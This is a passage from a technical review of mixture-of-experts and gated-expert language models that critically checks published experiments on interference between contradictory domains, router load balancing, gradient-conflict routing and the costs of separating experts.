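With enough capacity and training, a single network can fit a mixture of contradictory domains as well as any gated system. Experiments can therefore only show whether separate experts fit the mixture better for a given network size and training time. Separate experts did fit better in the experiments of Cortes and colleagues, both on the counting task and on real text. But the single networks were small or lightly trained, and parts of the design favoured the gated system.

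### The counting task

Cortes and colleagues built all their models for this task from one-layer transformers with two attention heads. They trained one expert on counting up and another on counting down, each for 800 steps of 64 sequences. They then froze both experts and trained a gate for another 800 steps. According to the paper, the single networks were either as large as the two experts combined or 1.5 times that size.

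These sizes can be checked using the published widths (the number of entries in each hidden vector). The table assumes standard transformers with separate embedding matrices for input and output tokens. Under that assumption, the gate adds 24% to the experts' weights, which matches the paper's figure.

| System | Width | Weights, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts and gate | 8, 8 and 6 | 6,400 |
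| Smaller single network | 16 | 5,500 |
| Larger single network | 20 | 7,200 |
| Two experts and causal router | 8, 8 and 10 | 7,300 |

The larger single network is about 1.4 times the size of the two experts, but only 1.1 times the size of the whole gated system.

Each size had two versions. The "fixed" version was trained on an even mix of the domains, and the "oracle" version was retrained from scratch on each of the 11 test mixes. Averaged over five runs, the gated system had a lower loss than the fixed networks on every test mix. It also had a lower loss than both oracles when domain A's share was between about 0.3 and 0.7, but a higher loss when the share was near 0 or 1.

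Cortes and colleagues conclude that one set of weights can't learn contradictory rules without a rise in entropy, even when the test mix is known. The ideal losses per prediction after the first token don't support this conclusion.

| Share of the rarer domain | Ideal oracle | Two perfect experts with equal weights | Best oracle that sees only the latest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.077 | 0 |
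| 10% | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.325 |
| 30% | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.611 |
| 50% | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.693 |

An ideal oracle ties with the gated system on an even mix and beats it on every other mix. If the gated system does better on mixes near the middle of the range, the oracles must have fallen short of what a single network can achieve, because of limited capacity or poor training. The concave shape of their loss curves adds no evidence, because a curve of best achievable losses is always concave.

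An oracle that used only the latest token would lose to perfect experts once the rarer domain supplied more than about 1.5% of the data. The crossover was instead near 0.3, so either the oracles also used some earlier tokens, or the gated system was well short of perfect, or both. Cortes and colleagues plot the losses but don't compare them with the ideal values.

### Training steps and depth

According to the paper, the single networks trained for 800 steps and learned from 102,000 sequences, but 800 steps of 64 sequences cover only 51,200. If the step count is right, a network trained on the even mix saw about 25,600 sequences from each domain, half as many as that domain's expert saw. If the networks made a full pass through the data, they took about 1,600 steps and saw as many sequences from each domain as its expert did. In both cases, the gate trained for an additional 800 steps.

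The result could be due to too few updates, though not to a lack of varied data. Only the single networks needed updates to get past the stage of an even split.

One layer is enough in principle, but the simplest one-layer solution uses a separate entry for each of the 100 tokens, and these networks had only 16 or 20 entries. More compact solutions exist, but 800 steps may not be enough to learn them. No baseline was deeper or trained for longer, and the larger single network had only 30% more weights than the smaller one. The experiment therefore can't show whether capacity or training limited the single networks.

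The variants with overlapping domains raise a further doubt. In one, half of domain A's sequences count down, so expert A trains on an even mix of both rules. It has to fit the same contradictory rules as the single network, with at most half the width. Even so, the oracles did better only when nearly all the test data came from domain B, and the gated system did better when most of it came from domain A.

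A plausible explanation for this is that the gate sent sequences that count down to expert B, which predicts them well, and left only the rest to expert A. Clean separation of the two rules can't be the cause, because no expert specialized in counting up. The result was similar when three quarters of the sequences in domain A counted down.

### Does the gate win by reading ahead?

The gate sets its weights using the whole sequence, while the single networks predict from left to right, so the system with the gate has an advantage. Requiring the system's probabilities to add up to 1 is meant to cancel it.

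Cortes and colleagues report that the total settled near 1, but their account of how it got there is inconsistent. They say the multiplier μ rose during the first pass through the data because the untrained gate's total was about 1/p, or one half for two experts. Under their own update rule, μ falls when the total is below 1, so a rising μ would mean the total was above 1. A gate with roughly equal weights also starts with a total near 1, rather than 1/p.

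The causal router is a better safeguard because its probabilities automatically add up to 1. Cortes and colleagues trained the router on 5,000 sequences sampled from the gated system. The router's loss was almost the same as the gate's, and lower than the larger fixed network's on every test mix, so reading ahead explains little of the gate's advantage.

The objection about training still applies with the router, because the experts, gate and router together took 3,200 steps, compared with 800 or 1,600 for a single network.

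About 3% of the sampled sequences changed direction partway through. A single expert generates each sequence, so these changes are the expert's own errors, which occur at roughly 0.4% of steps.

### Three sources of real text

For a test on real text, Cortes and colleagues used Wikipedia, source code in more than 30 programming languages, and educational web pages. They trained one small expert on each source, with 80,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and then a gate on all three. They compared this system, which had about 20 million weights, with a single network of 19.8 million weights and a mixture-of-experts model (MoE) of similar size. They trained all parts of the MoE jointly. Its attention layers were shared, and it routed each token among three feed-forward blocks.

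The table shows the loss in nats per token, with the standard deviation over five runs. The runs in the first column differ only in their starting weights, and those in the second differ only in their data.

| Model | Different starting weights | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia expert | 5.122 ± 0.005 | 5.118 ± 0.011 |
| Code expert | 4.722 ± 0.045 | 5.267 ± 0.788 |
| Web page expert | 5.623 ± 0.004 | 5.623 ± 0.006 |
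| Single network | 5.133 ± 0.010 | 5.306 ± 0.257 |
| Jointly trained MoE | 5.080 ± 0.009 | 5.245 ± 0.269 |
| Gated system | 4.994 ± 0.013 | 5.087 ± 0.141 |

With the data held constant, the gated system beat the single network by 0.139 nats per token and the MoE by 0.086. Both gaps were several times the spread between runs. With different data the gaps were larger, but the spread was also larger because the loss on code depended heavily on the sample.

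Reading ahead can't account for these gaps. No gate can give a sequence more probability than the best expert does. A system that starts with equal weights on the three experts gives the sequence at least a third of the best expert's probability, and it can predict from left to right by updating the weights with Bayes' rule. Its loss is therefore at most ln 3 (1.10 nats) per sequence, or 0.009 per token, higher than with any gate. Its loss would be 5.003 or less, still lower than that of the single network or the MoE, without any trained gate.

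But the gain does not seem to come from keeping the domains apart. The experts' losses, presumably each measured on the expert's own domain, average 5.156. A system that sent every sequence to its own domain's expert would then have done slightly worse than the single network. To reach 4.994, the gate must often have used an expert from another domain. That is plausible for Wikipedia and educational web pages, which Cortes and colleagues describe as similar.

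Much of the benefit may come from picking the best of three weak models for each sequence. Training three experts on random thirds of the combined data, with the same kind of gate, would be a useful control.

The match in size is also uncertain. Cortes and colleagues used the GPT-2 tokeniser, which has 50,257 tokens, and report a width of 256 for the experts. A single vocabulary table of that size would have 12.9 million weights, about twice the 6.5 million they report for a whole expert, so one of these figures must be wrong. In the single network, the input and output tables would take up about 18.5 million of the 19.8 million weights. We therefore can't infer much from the equal totals about how much capacity each system had beyond storing its vocabulary.

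Cortes and colleagues also tested both systems on seven mixes of the three sources, and the gated system had a lower loss on all of them, by 0.098 to 0.181 nats. But the losses on different mixes are inconsistent. A fixed model's loss on a mix is the average of its losses on the sources, weighted by their shares. Two of the mixes were one third Wikipedia, one with half code and the other with half web pages, so their losses must average to the loss for equal shares. The single network's losses on these two mixes average 5.277, but its loss for equal shares was 5.133. For the gated system, the corresponding figures are 5.128 and 4.994.

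The figures match only when the share of code stays the same, so the code samples probably differed between mixes. Comparisons between mixes are therefore unsound, though comparing systems on the same mix may still be valid.

### The run with billions of weights

In a much larger run, Cortes and colleagues combined three experts of 1.6 billion weights each and compared them with a single network of 4.9 billion. The combined experts had a loss of 4.734 nats per token and the single network had a loss of 4.829, a gap of 0.095.

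These losses are very high for networks of this size. A loss of 4.829 nats is equivalent to guessing among 125 equally likely tokens, and the small single network reached 5.133 with about 1/250 of the weights. *No Need to Talk* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 2.21 nats, equivalent to 9.11 equally likely tokens, for an ordinary network of 1.3 billion weights trained on web text. That network's text was different and its sequences were eight times as long, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 2.6 nats.

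Cortes and colleagues don't report how much data the large run used. Judging by the losses, training appears to have stopped early, so the gap may reflect how fast each system learns rather than how well it can eventually perform. More training could narrow or widen the gap. In Dag and colleagues' multilingual experiments, interference appeared only after long training.

### Comparisons on data made from several rules

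The most extensive controlled comparison is older. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small models on artificial data with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, the input is two random numbers and a label c that names the rule, and the correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

Without the label the rules would contradict each other, so the task is a contradiction with a cue. Other versions used rules suited to attention layers and recurrent networks. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs with roughly equal numbers of weights:

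- a single network;
- a modular network whose modules and routing both depend on the whole input;
- a modular network whose router sees only the label;
- a modular network in which the label assigns each rule to its own module.

The design with assigned modules performed best most often and learned fastest, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn their own routing generally beat the single network, but often only slightly. With few rules, the single network did about as well and sometimes better.

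Learned routing often left some modules unused and assigned several rules to others. The problem got worse with more rules, and it occurred even when the router's only input was the label. This may be partly because these networks add up their modules' weighted outputs, the kind of blending that Jacobs and colleagues had abandoned in 1991.

Frozen experts trained on known domains avoid this problem because the developer supplies the division. They resemble the design with assigned modules, so their success is little evidence that systems can discover the domains themselves. The counting task also has only two rules, and Mittal and colleagues found little advantage for modular designs with so few rules. They trained every model on a constant supply of new examples but did not tune the training settings, and tuning could change some of the close results.

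Results on other artificial tasks also depend on how training finds the modules. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) compares networks on regression tasks built from sine waves. On a version with a nonlinear modular structure, a single network scored 1.302 and an ordinary modular one 0.555, where lower is better. On the plain version, the single network beat the ordinary modular one. A modular network trained with a method designed to find the right modules beat both. The modules add their outputs to solve one complex task, so the experiment doesn't directly test contradictory rules.

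Kawata and colleagues simulated conflicting gradients with two clusters of inputs and eight experts. Training proceeded as their proof describes, and after about 13.5 million examples the experts had learned both their own cluster's function and the one common to both clusters. But the simulation did not include a single network for comparison. It also used functions that begin at the third order, while the proof that a single network fails assumes the fifth order or higher.

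### Separate experts on web text

Filippova and colleagues compared separate experts with a single network on ordinary web text, using better-trained models. They split the text among up to 32 experts with small routers of 4.4 million weights, which read only the first 256 tokens of each 1,024-token sequence. The routers learned to group the text without domain labels. Each expert had the same architecture as the single network and trained alone on its share of the text. Both systems trained on the same total number of tokens.

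With experts of 1.3 billion weights, perplexity (the equivalent number of equally likely tokens) was up to almost 18% lower than for the single network. This is a reduction of about 0.2 nats per token, with less than 1% more computation in training and less than 3% more at inference. With experts of 335 million weights, perplexity was nearly 14% lower. Even if the scores include the tokens that the router reads, choosing among 32 experts can exaggerate the improvement by at most ln 32 nats per sequence, or about 0.003 nats per token.

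This comparison matches the models on computation but not on stored weights. The 32 larger experts hold about 42 billion weights, while the single network holds 1.3 billion. The 32 smaller experts hold about 10.7 billion. Their perplexity was 9.07, barely better than the single network's 9.11, though they needed only a third as much computation to run.

Four of the smaller experts would have about as many weights as that single network. Since the gain grew with the number of experts, four would probably have done worse. On this evidence, separate experts let a model use more weights with little extra computation, but a single network may make better use of a fixed number of weights.

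## Do ordinary mixture-of-experts models give the same protection?

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models (MoEs) give only partial protection against conflicting domains. Frozen experts that share no weights can't interfere with one another. An ordinary MoE trains its experts together and uses its other layers for every input, and nothing in its training makes the router keep domains apart. In the real-text test by Cortes and colleagues, the jointly trained MoE did better than the single network but worse than the frozen experts with a gate.

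### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. An MoE replaces feed-forward layers with sets of parallel feed-forward networks, the experts. In each set, a router multiplies the token's hidden vector x by a table of weights W to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

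g = softmax(Wx).

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities, which is called top-k routing, and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

The router makes this choice for every token in every MoE layer, so neighbouring words can go to different experts. Some designs add shared experts, which process every token. MoE models are appealing because they are efficient. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites models that use only 2% to 15% of their weights for each token.

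If training minimises only the prediction loss, the router can collapse onto a few experts. An expert that happens to get more tokens early learns faster, so the router sends it even more. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, trained text classifiers that used one expert per example and had no loss term to prevent collapse. A single expert dominated in 17 of 25 runs. When one expert takes every input, all the domains share its weights and lose the protection of separate experts.

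Developers usually prevent collapse with a load-balancing loss, such as

L_balance = n Σ f_i P_i,

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. Take four experts and one choice per token. If the probabilities match the shares, the loss is 1 when all four are equally busy, 2.08 when one expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, and 4 when one expert gets everything. Training adds a small multiple of this loss to the prediction loss.

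The formula has no term for domains. In the counting example with two experts, it has the same value whether each direction has its own expert or both directions use both experts equally.

### Where the domains still meet

Tokens from every domain pass through the same attention layers, so gradients can conflict there as they do in a single network. The router also depends on these layers, because they produce the hidden vector it takes as input.

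*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves that tokens with similar hidden vectors must get similar router scores, since the router only multiplies the vector by a matrix, and confirms this in five trained models. The router can therefore send the token 41 to one expert when counting up and to another when counting down only if earlier layers have already made its hidden vectors different in the two cases.

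Routing depends more on context in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the experts that processed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. Early layers route mostly by the token itself, so contradictory domains, which contain the same tokens, would tend to use the same early experts.

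Routing can still remove conflict that an ordinary layer can't. Suppose the hidden vectors for 41 in the two domains have a cosine of 0.9. In an ordinary layer, 90% of the conflict between the errors remains on the weights. A router that picks one expert per token can use the small difference between the vectors to send them to different experts, which reduces the conflict on the experts' weights to zero.

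In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to play eight Atari games, using either ordinary feed-forward layers or MoE layers with one shared expert and eight routed ones. They measured conflict in several parts of the network as the most negative cosine between any two games' gradients. Conflict was lower with MoE layers than with ordinary ones, both in the layers themselves and at their input. In the encoder, which processes the images for all the games, conflict was about the same in both designs.

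Within the MoE layers, the shared expert had most of the conflict and the routed experts had almost none. The shared expert had more conflict than the layer as a whole, because perpendicular gradients in the routed experts bring the layer's cosine closer to zero. The low conflict in the routed experts is partly due to how Pu and colleagues define it. They count a game's gradient as zero on any expert it doesn't use, so two games that use different experts can't conflict there.

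The final model, ScaleZero, averaged 0.39 on 26 Atari games, where 1 is human level. The earlier joint model without experts averaged 0.31, and 26 separately trained agents averaged 0.38. The median scores were less favourable to ScaleZero, at 0.16 for both joint models and 0.21 for the separate agents. ScaleZero also has a different image encoder, so the experts may not explain all of its improvement over the earlier model, although replacing the feed-forward layers with MoE layers was the most helpful single change in a test on eight games.

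### How many experts do two domains share?

Suppose each of two domains picks k of M experts at random. Each of the first domain's experts has a probability of k/M of being in the second domain's set, so the average number of shared experts is

k × k/M = k²/M.

| Experts chosen | Shared on average | Chance of sharing at least one | Average shared fraction of each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 83% | 50% |
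| 4 of 8 | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 8 of 64 | 1 | 68% | 12.5% |
| 8 of 128 | 0.5 | 41% | 6.25% |

When each token uses 8 of 64 experts, two domains share one expert on average. Adding experts reduces the overlap, but using more of them per token increases it quickly.

Pu and colleagues derive a bound on how much gradient conflict this overlap can cause. Each domain has a list of its gradient sizes on the experts. If G is the greatest conflict on any single expert, the conflict over the whole layer is at most G times the cosine between the two domains' lists. If each domain uses eight experts equally and the two domains share one, that cosine is 1/8. The layer's conflict is then at most G/8, but the conflict on the shared expert can still be G. If the two domains' gradients on that expert were directly opposed, their cosine over the layer would be only −0.125, but every update to the shared expert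 for one domain would still work against the other.

They also bound the expected conflict early in training, when the router's choices are close to random. If each of K tasks picks one of M experts, the expected conflict is at most

G × (1 − M! / ((M − K)! M^K)).

The factor after G is the probability that at least two tasks pick the same expert. With 64 experts, it is 1.6% for two tasks and 37% for eight. With eight tasks and eight experts, as in the Atari experiment, it is 99.8%, so the bound guarantees almost no reduction.

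Once the router has settled, the bound becomes approximately G × U/(ab), where a and b are the numbers of experts that the two tasks use and U is the number they share. This formula assumes that each task uses one of its experts at a time. With a = b = 8, the factor U/(ab) is 1/64 if the tasks share one expert and 1/8 if they share all eight. In a model that runs all eight of a task's experts for every token, two tasks that share all eight get no protection.

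Pu and colleagues present these results as proof that an MoE layer has a strictly lower upper bound on conflict than an ordinary layer. The MoE layer's actual conflict could still be higher, because G may differ between the two designs. Their analysis of the trained router also assumes that each task's inputs form recognisable clusters, so it doesn't cover contradictions without a cue.

A real model routes each token separately, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that each domain has one fixed set of experts. If the model picked 8 of 64 experts at random for each token, a passage of 35 tokens would use about 99% of them. Two domains would then overlap almost completely, however many experts the layer had. Protection therefore depends on whether tokens from one domain consistently go to the same experts.

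### Why experts often don't follow domains

The load-balancing loss can spread a domain's tokens across all the experts. Training usually splits each batch among many processors, and developers often compute the loss separately on each part, which may hold only a few documents. If all the documents in a part are about mathematics, the loss is lowest when their tokens are divided equally among the experts. Lasy and colleagues give this as one of two reasons to expect that experts won't specialise in broad domains.

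Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe the same effect in terms of hidden vectors. They write each vector in a batch as μ + ξ, where μ is shared by all the tokens and ξ is specific to one token. They prove that, when router scores are small, a router close to the minimum of the balancing loss must ignore μ, because μ pushes every token towards the same experts. In a batch from one domain, μ may well include the cue that identifies the domain. They suggest this may explain an earlier finding by Qiu and colleagues that models balanced on small batches used the same experts whatever the topic.

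Lasy and colleagues' other reason is that an expert may work better with unrelated subjects than with related ones, because features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference. They support this with an analogy to earlier work on single neurons and don't test it directly. If they are right, this helps contradictory domains little, because their similar inputs make them especially likely to interfere inside an expert.

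Experts can also specialise in something other than a domain. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by how a standard MoE routed them. The groups matched kinds of words, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were spread over many groups. An expert for prepositions gets gradients from every domain that uses them.

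### What open models show

In most measurements on open models, domains share many experts, but the number varies between measurements. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark into nine domains, including mathematics, law and biology. For each domain, they listed the k experts with the highest average probability in each layer. To compare two domains, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

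| Model | Experts used per token | Average overlap | Overlap if exactly the random average were shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

An overlap of 0.87 between lists of eight experts means that two domains share about 7.4 experts, compared with one or fewer for random lists. In the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues tabulated, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the total routing probability in every domain. Suppressing the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39% to 3–12%, depending on the layer. The researchers did not suppress an equal number of other experts for comparison.

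These figures may overstate the overlap. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may be the same piece of formatting in every domain, in which case a router would be likely to choose similar experts for it across domains.

Lasy and colleagues broke hidden vectors into interpretable features and, for each expert, found the 20 that best predicted when it was active. They sorted the features into about 50 topics. In one late layer of each model, an expert's 20 features covered 11.3 topics on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, while random features would cover about 16.6. The experts were therefore more coherent than chance but far from having one topic each. One topic is a strict standard, however, because a broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50.

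Other evidence suggests more specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the developers' reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, a model with hundreds of billions of weights, as showing that different domains activate markedly different experts. But the report on Mixtral, an earlier model, found little specialisation. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that specialisation is still hard to measure on real data because nobody knows the correct division in advance.

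Shared experts also don't prove harmful interference. None of these measurements compared gradients or tested whether training on one domain damaged another. Dag and colleagues did measure damage in their multilingual experiments, and ordinary experts removed most of it, but that improvement could come from extra capacity as well as from separation.

### Moving tokens that conflict with their expert

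If ordinary training doesn't keep conflicting examples apart, developers can use the gradients to guide the router. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model*, did this for models that answer questions about images. Each training step first computes every token's gradient on the expert that processed it, without changing any weights. A token counts as conflicting if its gradient has a negative cosine with the average gradient of all the tokens in that expert. An extra loss then lowers the router's score for that token's current expert, making the router more likely to send the token to a different one.

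They added this loss to MoE-LLaVA, a model in which each token uses two of the four experts in a layer. With a small language model, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 58.0. With a larger one and a stronger image encoder, it rose from 62.9 to 63.5 after training on 665,000 examples, and from 63.8 to 64.9 after training on a more varied set of 1,021,000. Yang, Shen and colleagues expected the gain to be larger with more varied data, because such data should contain more conflicts.

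The method has a much larger lead in the paper's main comparison, averaging 61.0 against 54.9 on a larger set of benchmarks, but most of that gap probably comes from additional training data. The individual scores match those of the new method trained on 1,021,000 examples and the baseline trained on 665,000.

The gain also depends on how a conflict is defined. Yang, Shen and colleagues varied the cosine threshold on five benchmarks, where the baseline averages 46.7. Their method averages 47.6 with a threshold of 0, but only 46.7 with 0.1 or −0.1. Because the gain disappears after such small changes, it could be partly chance.

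The experiment also tested a simple form of separation by domain, which sent each example to one of the four experts according to its task. This did worse than the learned router, with an average score of 55.0 against 57.3. I calculated the 55.0 from the individual scores, because the table's average of 48.9 doesn't match them. Dividing data by task label can put compatible examples in different experts, so that training on one no longer improves performance on the other. It also can't separate image tokens from text tokens within the same example.

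Yang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because a token's gradient shows whether the token conflicts with its current expert, but not which other expert would suit it better.

### Balanced use is not specialisation

Li and colleagues address this problem by scoring whole groupings of examples. Their method, gradient-aligned routing, computes one gradient g_m for each small group of examples from the same task. If p_mk is the probability that the router sends group m to expert k, the method rewards the router with

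Σ_k |Σ_m p_mk g_m|² / (Σ_m p_mk + ε).

The numerator is large when the gradients that go to one expert point the same way, and small when they cancel. The denominator is the expert's load plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Without dividing by load, sending ten times as many matching gradients to one expert would multiply that expert's reward by 100.

When two groups have exactly opposite gradients of length 1, as at the end of training in the counting example, sending both to one expert cancels the gradients and gives a reward of 0, while sending them to different experts gives 1 + 1 = 2. The score can also differ between groupings that contain no conflict. For three gradients of length 1, with cosines of 0.9 between the first two and 0.2 between the other pairs, placing the first two together gives 2.9 and either alternative gives 2.2. The method of Yang, Shen and colleagues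 would not change any of these three groupings, because no cosine is negative.

Li and colleagues tested their method on five mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. There were eight experts, and each input used four of them. The table shows averages for two frozen language models with small trainable experts. An expert counts as regularly used if it has at least half of an equal share of the load. Purity is the share of an expert's total gradient size that comes from its main task.

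| Training method | Accuracy | Variance of load | Experts in regular use | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 75.9% | 0.031 | 52% | 0.44 |
| CAGrad | 76.3% | 0.030 | 53% | 0.44 |
| With a load-balancing loss | 75.7% | 0.008 | 75% | 0.44 |
| Moving conflicting tokens (adapted from Yang, Shen and colleagues) | 74.4% | 0.001 | 97% | 0.42 |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 77.0% | 0.015 | 62% | 0.56 |

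The load-balancing loss made the experts' loads much more even but left purity unchanged. Moving conflicting tokens made the loads almost perfectly even, but purity and accuracy were lower than with training on the prediction loss alone. Gradient-aligned routing had less even loads than either method but the highest purity and accuracy. Even loads are therefore not evidence that the experts specialize in different tasks, since a router that chose experts at random would also balance the load perfectly.

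Accuracy was 1.10 percentage points higher than with the prediction loss alone (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.53). When Li and colleagues trained all of another language model, the gain was 1.07 points. With one expert per example, a single expert had dominated 17 of 25 runs. Gradient-aligned routing reduced that number to 1 and raised accuracy by 1.06 points. The extra computation added about 4% to each training step in one measurement.

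It's less clear that separating the tasks produced these gains. In control experiments that trained on only one task at a time, gradient-aligned routing still raised accuracy by 0.93 points. Those runs had no other task to separate, so the method must also help in some other way, perhaps by grouping similar examples within a task. The gain was larger in mixtures of seven or eight tasks (1.34 points) than in mixtures of five or six (0.73), as one would expect if separation matters, but the mixtures contained different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

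*Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (Gan and Lei, 2025) uses gradient conflict to change the experts themselves. The experts share a pool of weights, and when two experts' gradients oppose each other on the same weights, training weakens the connections responsible. The tests use small images of digits, Japanese characters and clothing, a very different setting from large language models.

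### Giving each document its own pool of experts

*EMO* takes a simpler approach that needs neither gradients nor domain labels. Tokens in one document usually belong to the same domain, so Wang, Bhagia and Min make them share a pool of experts. For each document, they average the router's probabilities over all the tokens and keep the d experts with the highest averages. The router then picks each token's k experts from that pool. They vary d at random between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size.

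This rule conflicts with load balancing on small batches, which spreads a document's tokens across all the experts while the rule keeps them within one pool. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that this conflict made training unstable, and solved it by computing the balancing loss over many more documents at once. The load can then be even across experts overall, even though each document uses only some of them.

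They trained this model and a standard MoE on the same trillion tokens. Both had 14 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for each token, and 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. They then kept only the experts that the router used most in a given domain and tested the reduced model on questions from that domain.

| Experts kept | Drop with document pools | Drop in the standard MoE |
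|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

The standard MoE scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a drop of 15 points would leave it only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. In the standard model, each domain evidently depends on experts throughout the layer, while document pools concentrate what a domain needs in a small set of experts. A handful of examples from the domain was enough to find that set.

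The routing also changed, with tokens now falling into groups such as health, news reporting and US politics. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared how 24 kinds of web page used the experts. For most pairs, the cosine similarity between their patterns of use was above 0.6 in the standard model. With document pools it was below 0.4, especially in later layers.

The clearer division did not improve the complete model overall. It scored 42.8% on MMLU, slightly above the standard MoE, but was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the four other sets of tests. Interference between ordinary domains may have done little harm to the standard model, or the restricted choice of experts may have cancelled the benefit. Wang, Bhagia and Min did not measure gradient conflict, and every domain still uses the same attention layers and shared expert.

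Contradictory domains would be a harder test. Two documents that follow opposite rules get different pools only if the router's average probabilities differ between them, which again requires a cue. The average also covers the whole document, so during training the experts available for an early token depend on later text. In the counting example, the pool could reveal the direction before the second token, but that information isn't available at that point when the model generates text.

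### Training the experts apart and joining them later

Some developers divide the data into domains in advance, train experts on them separately and then merge the experts into one MoE, as in Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025). Branch-Train-MiX trains several copies of one model, each on its own domain. It then uses the copies' feed-forward layers as the experts and averages the remaining weights, including those in the attention layers. Finally, it trains the merged model jointly so that the router learns where to send each token.

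While the copies train separately, their gradients can't conflict. But the averaged attention layers are a compromise between the domains, and joint training again updates the shared weights on data from all of them. The design is therefore closer to an ordinary MoE than to frozen experts behind a gate. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that it needs domain labels for the training data, and that fixed domains make the model less flexible and limit its overall performance.

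They tried a small version of the same idea with their own model by taking out 32 experts, fine-tuning them separately and putting them back among the other 96. The rejoined model did better than the original but not as well as the 32 experts on their own, so some of what the experts had learned separately did not carry over to the full model.

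## What does separation cost, and can specialists be put back into one network?

Training on each domain separately prevents interference between domains, but it also prevents learning in one domain from improving performance in another. The separated system needs a router, which can choose the wrong specialist, and it usually needs more memory than a single network. As a compromise, several developers in 2026 trained a specialist for each domain, used the specialists to teach one student network, and deployed only the student.

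### Inputs that need two experts

Some inputs need two domains at once. Cortes and colleagues imagined a cat expert and a dog expert being used to compare cats and dogs. A token-by-token router can't give any word a higher probability than the better expert does. If the cat expert gives the right next word a probability of 0.02 and the dog expert gives it 0.01, the loss on that word is at least −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats, whatever the router does. A network trained on comparisons might give the word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats.

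Inputs that need two skills in succession are easier, because the router can switch experts partway through. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) describes a robot controller that used one expert to grasp a book and another to put it in place. The learned router failed to combine skills in new ways, but the researchers did better when they chose the experts by hand. In one case the gripper had moved past an object, and selecting the grasping expert again led to a successful grasp, so the failure came from the routing and not from a missing skill.

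Even rare routing mistakes can add a lot of loss if the router picks a single expert. Suppose each counting specialist gives the other domain's next token a probability of 0.0001. Picking the wrong specialist then gives a loss of 9.21 nats on that token, so a router that errs on 1% of tokens adds 0.092 nats per token on average. This is more than the 0.077 nats per prediction that the contradiction itself adds for an ideal network that uses the history.

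### When does separation pay?

Huang and Lim (2026), in *Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation*, weigh the gains and losses for one group of inputs at a time. When groups share weights, a small step for one group helps another if the inner product of their gradients is positive and harms it if the inner product is negative. Separation benefits a group if

N > P + D + E,

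where N is the negative transfer that separation removes, P is the positive transfer it gives up, D is the weakening of the group's own updates under routing, and E is a bound on a further error term.

Suppose three groups are equally common, and group a's gradient has an inner product of −0.4 with group b's and +0.3 with group c's. Completely isolating group a removes harm of 0.4/3 = 0.133 but also removes help of 0.3/3 = 0.100, leaving only 0.033 to offset D and E. Separating group a only from group b avoids the harm and keeps the help from sharing weights with group c. Huang and Lim therefore recommend a shared part that processes every input, plus routed parts for whatever conflicts. Their condition uses gradients at a single setting of the weights, so, like the cosine, it misses damage from curvature.

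They applied the idea to a 4-billion-weight image generator, dividing its feed-forward layers into one shared slice and several routed ones. On GenEval, which tests whether images match their descriptions, the undivided model scored 0.787. A version that ran four of seven routed slices scored 0.822, but running three of seven gave 0.781 and one of three gave 0.742, so dividing the layers was not enough on its own to raise the score.

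The condition also leaves out memory and speed. The best version used about 10% fewer weights per step than the undivided model, but its peak memory was 40.0 gigabytes instead of 16.7, and each image took 0.226 seconds instead of 0.186. The version with only three routed slices needed even more memory, 46.8 gigabytes, so the number of experts can't fully explain the increase.

### A generalist beside the specialists

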